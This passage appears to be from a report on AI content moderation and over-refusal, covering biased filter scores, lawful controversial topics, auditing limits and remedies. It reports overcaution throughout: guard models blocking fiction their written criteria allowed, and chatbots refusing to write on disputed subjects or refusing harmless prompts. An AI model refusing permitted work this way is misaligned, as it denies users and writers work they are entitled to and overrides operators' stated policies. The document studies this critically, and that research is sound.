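A guard model can also be too cautious even when it has a clear rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models written criteria for what to block. The models still sometimes flagged text that the criteria allowed, apparently relying on general ideas about safety. A horror app whose policy allows fictional violence may therefore still have some murder scenes blocked.

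These tests are a poor guide to which product will interrupt a writer least. Suppose two story apps use the same model, and only one adds a strict output filter. The model's XSTest score would be the same for both apps, but the filtered app would interrupt its users more often. Moderation can also depend on how people reach the model. Lipphardt and colleagues found that chatbots' websites consistently moderated more strictly than the developer services. A fair comparison would run the same harmless prompts through the finished products and record each refusal by the model and each block by a filter.

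### Lawful but controversial subjects

Surveys of how chatbots handle controversial speech can give very different results because they test different tasks. When Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The Future of Free Speech, a Vanderbilt think tank, initially found a rate of 40% or more when it asked chatbots to write about disputed subjects. A model may repeat an encyclopedia's account of a dispute but refuse to argue for one side.

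The sponsors of such surveys may have their own interests. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, the think tank's researchers describe it as independent and nonpartisan, but their article doesn't name its funders. The think tank's purpose is to defend free speech, which may affect the prompts it chooses. Meta, which makes language models, funds the Oversight Board and therefore its research on chatbots and repressive governments.

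Dai and colleagues also sent the Wikipedia passages directly to OpenAI's filter to test it separately from the models. They repeated the tests every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing some about abortion medication in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills at about the same time as the September change, but the timing alone doesn't show that the bill caused it.

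### Have the filters improved?

Chatbots seem to refuse less than they used to. The think tank's second survey found fewer refusals, and The Future of Free Speech (2025) cites its own article on that survey, whose title says chatbots "show progress".

There is less evidence that the filters have improved. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments after about three months and got much the same results. Their audit and the television study both tested OpenAI's filter before the company released its current classifier in September 2024. OpenAI reports better results for that classifier in several categories, but doesn't break them down by the group a text describes. Chance and Chang found that the newer classifier still often gave reclaimed slurs high scores for harassment and hate.

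Jigsaw is closing Perspective, so researchers will no longer be able to repeat old tests on it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) examines this decision. Perspective was one of the better-documented services, and it had the smallest differences between groups in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues.

### Replies and remedies

*Lost in Moderation* includes no replies from the five companies, but their documentation leaves much of the responsibility to customers. Jigsaw advises against removing text without human review. Google tells customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy." OpenAI recommends splitting long texts into pieces of fewer than 2,000 characters for better accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI doesn't explain what to do when only one piece is flagged, which leaves developers to decide whether one bloody paragraph should block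 a whole chapter.

The best-known remedy for bias is to train a classifier on sentences that are identical except for the group named, much as OpenAI did with its templates. When Proebsting and colleagues tested OpenAI's filter on similar sentences, it wrongly flagged very few about most groups, but the rate for text about gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people was still 3.6 times the average. The filter also showed clear differences between groups on film and television plots, so what it learned from short templates didn't fully carry over to longer writing.

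Other remedies aim to reduce refusals by the model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains models on 18 types of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those that apply a violent verb to an object or place a harmful theme in an explicitly fictional story. Similar examples could have helped AI Dungeon's filter handle the text about the laptop. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces some needless refusals to stock phrases in the training examples. Models trained on examples that only explained the danger still refused harmful requests, but were better at recognising harmless ones.

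### What outsiders can't test

An outside researcher can send a filter any text but usually can't see the threshold at which it acts. Mahomed and colleagues had to infer OpenAI's default thresholds from nearly 270,000 results. They placed the violence threshold very close to 0.62, but could only narrow the hate threshold to between 0.34 and 0.57 because few scripts had scores in that range. Developers can also set different thresholds, so even knowing the exact defaults wouldn't tell a researcher what a particular app blocks.

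Large tests take time and money. Perspective accepted one query a second, and Hartmann and colleagues needed two weeks of continuous requests to explain the errors of Perspective and Microsoft's filter. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 queries, or $400 for a million.

The biggest gap is in data about real use. Without a company's logs, outsiders can't tell how often a filter stops harmless stories, which users it stops most, or how many of them give up. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the law didn't require Jigsaw to provide such data, even though it covered Google, which has the same parent company.

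An auditor could use the method in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* without access to the model, because it uses logged decisions and labels that show whether each decision was right. But for private fiction, somebody would have to read the stories to supply those labels. An outside audit of an app like AI Dungeon would therefore need players to volunteer their adventures, and those with the most private stories would be the least likely to do so.
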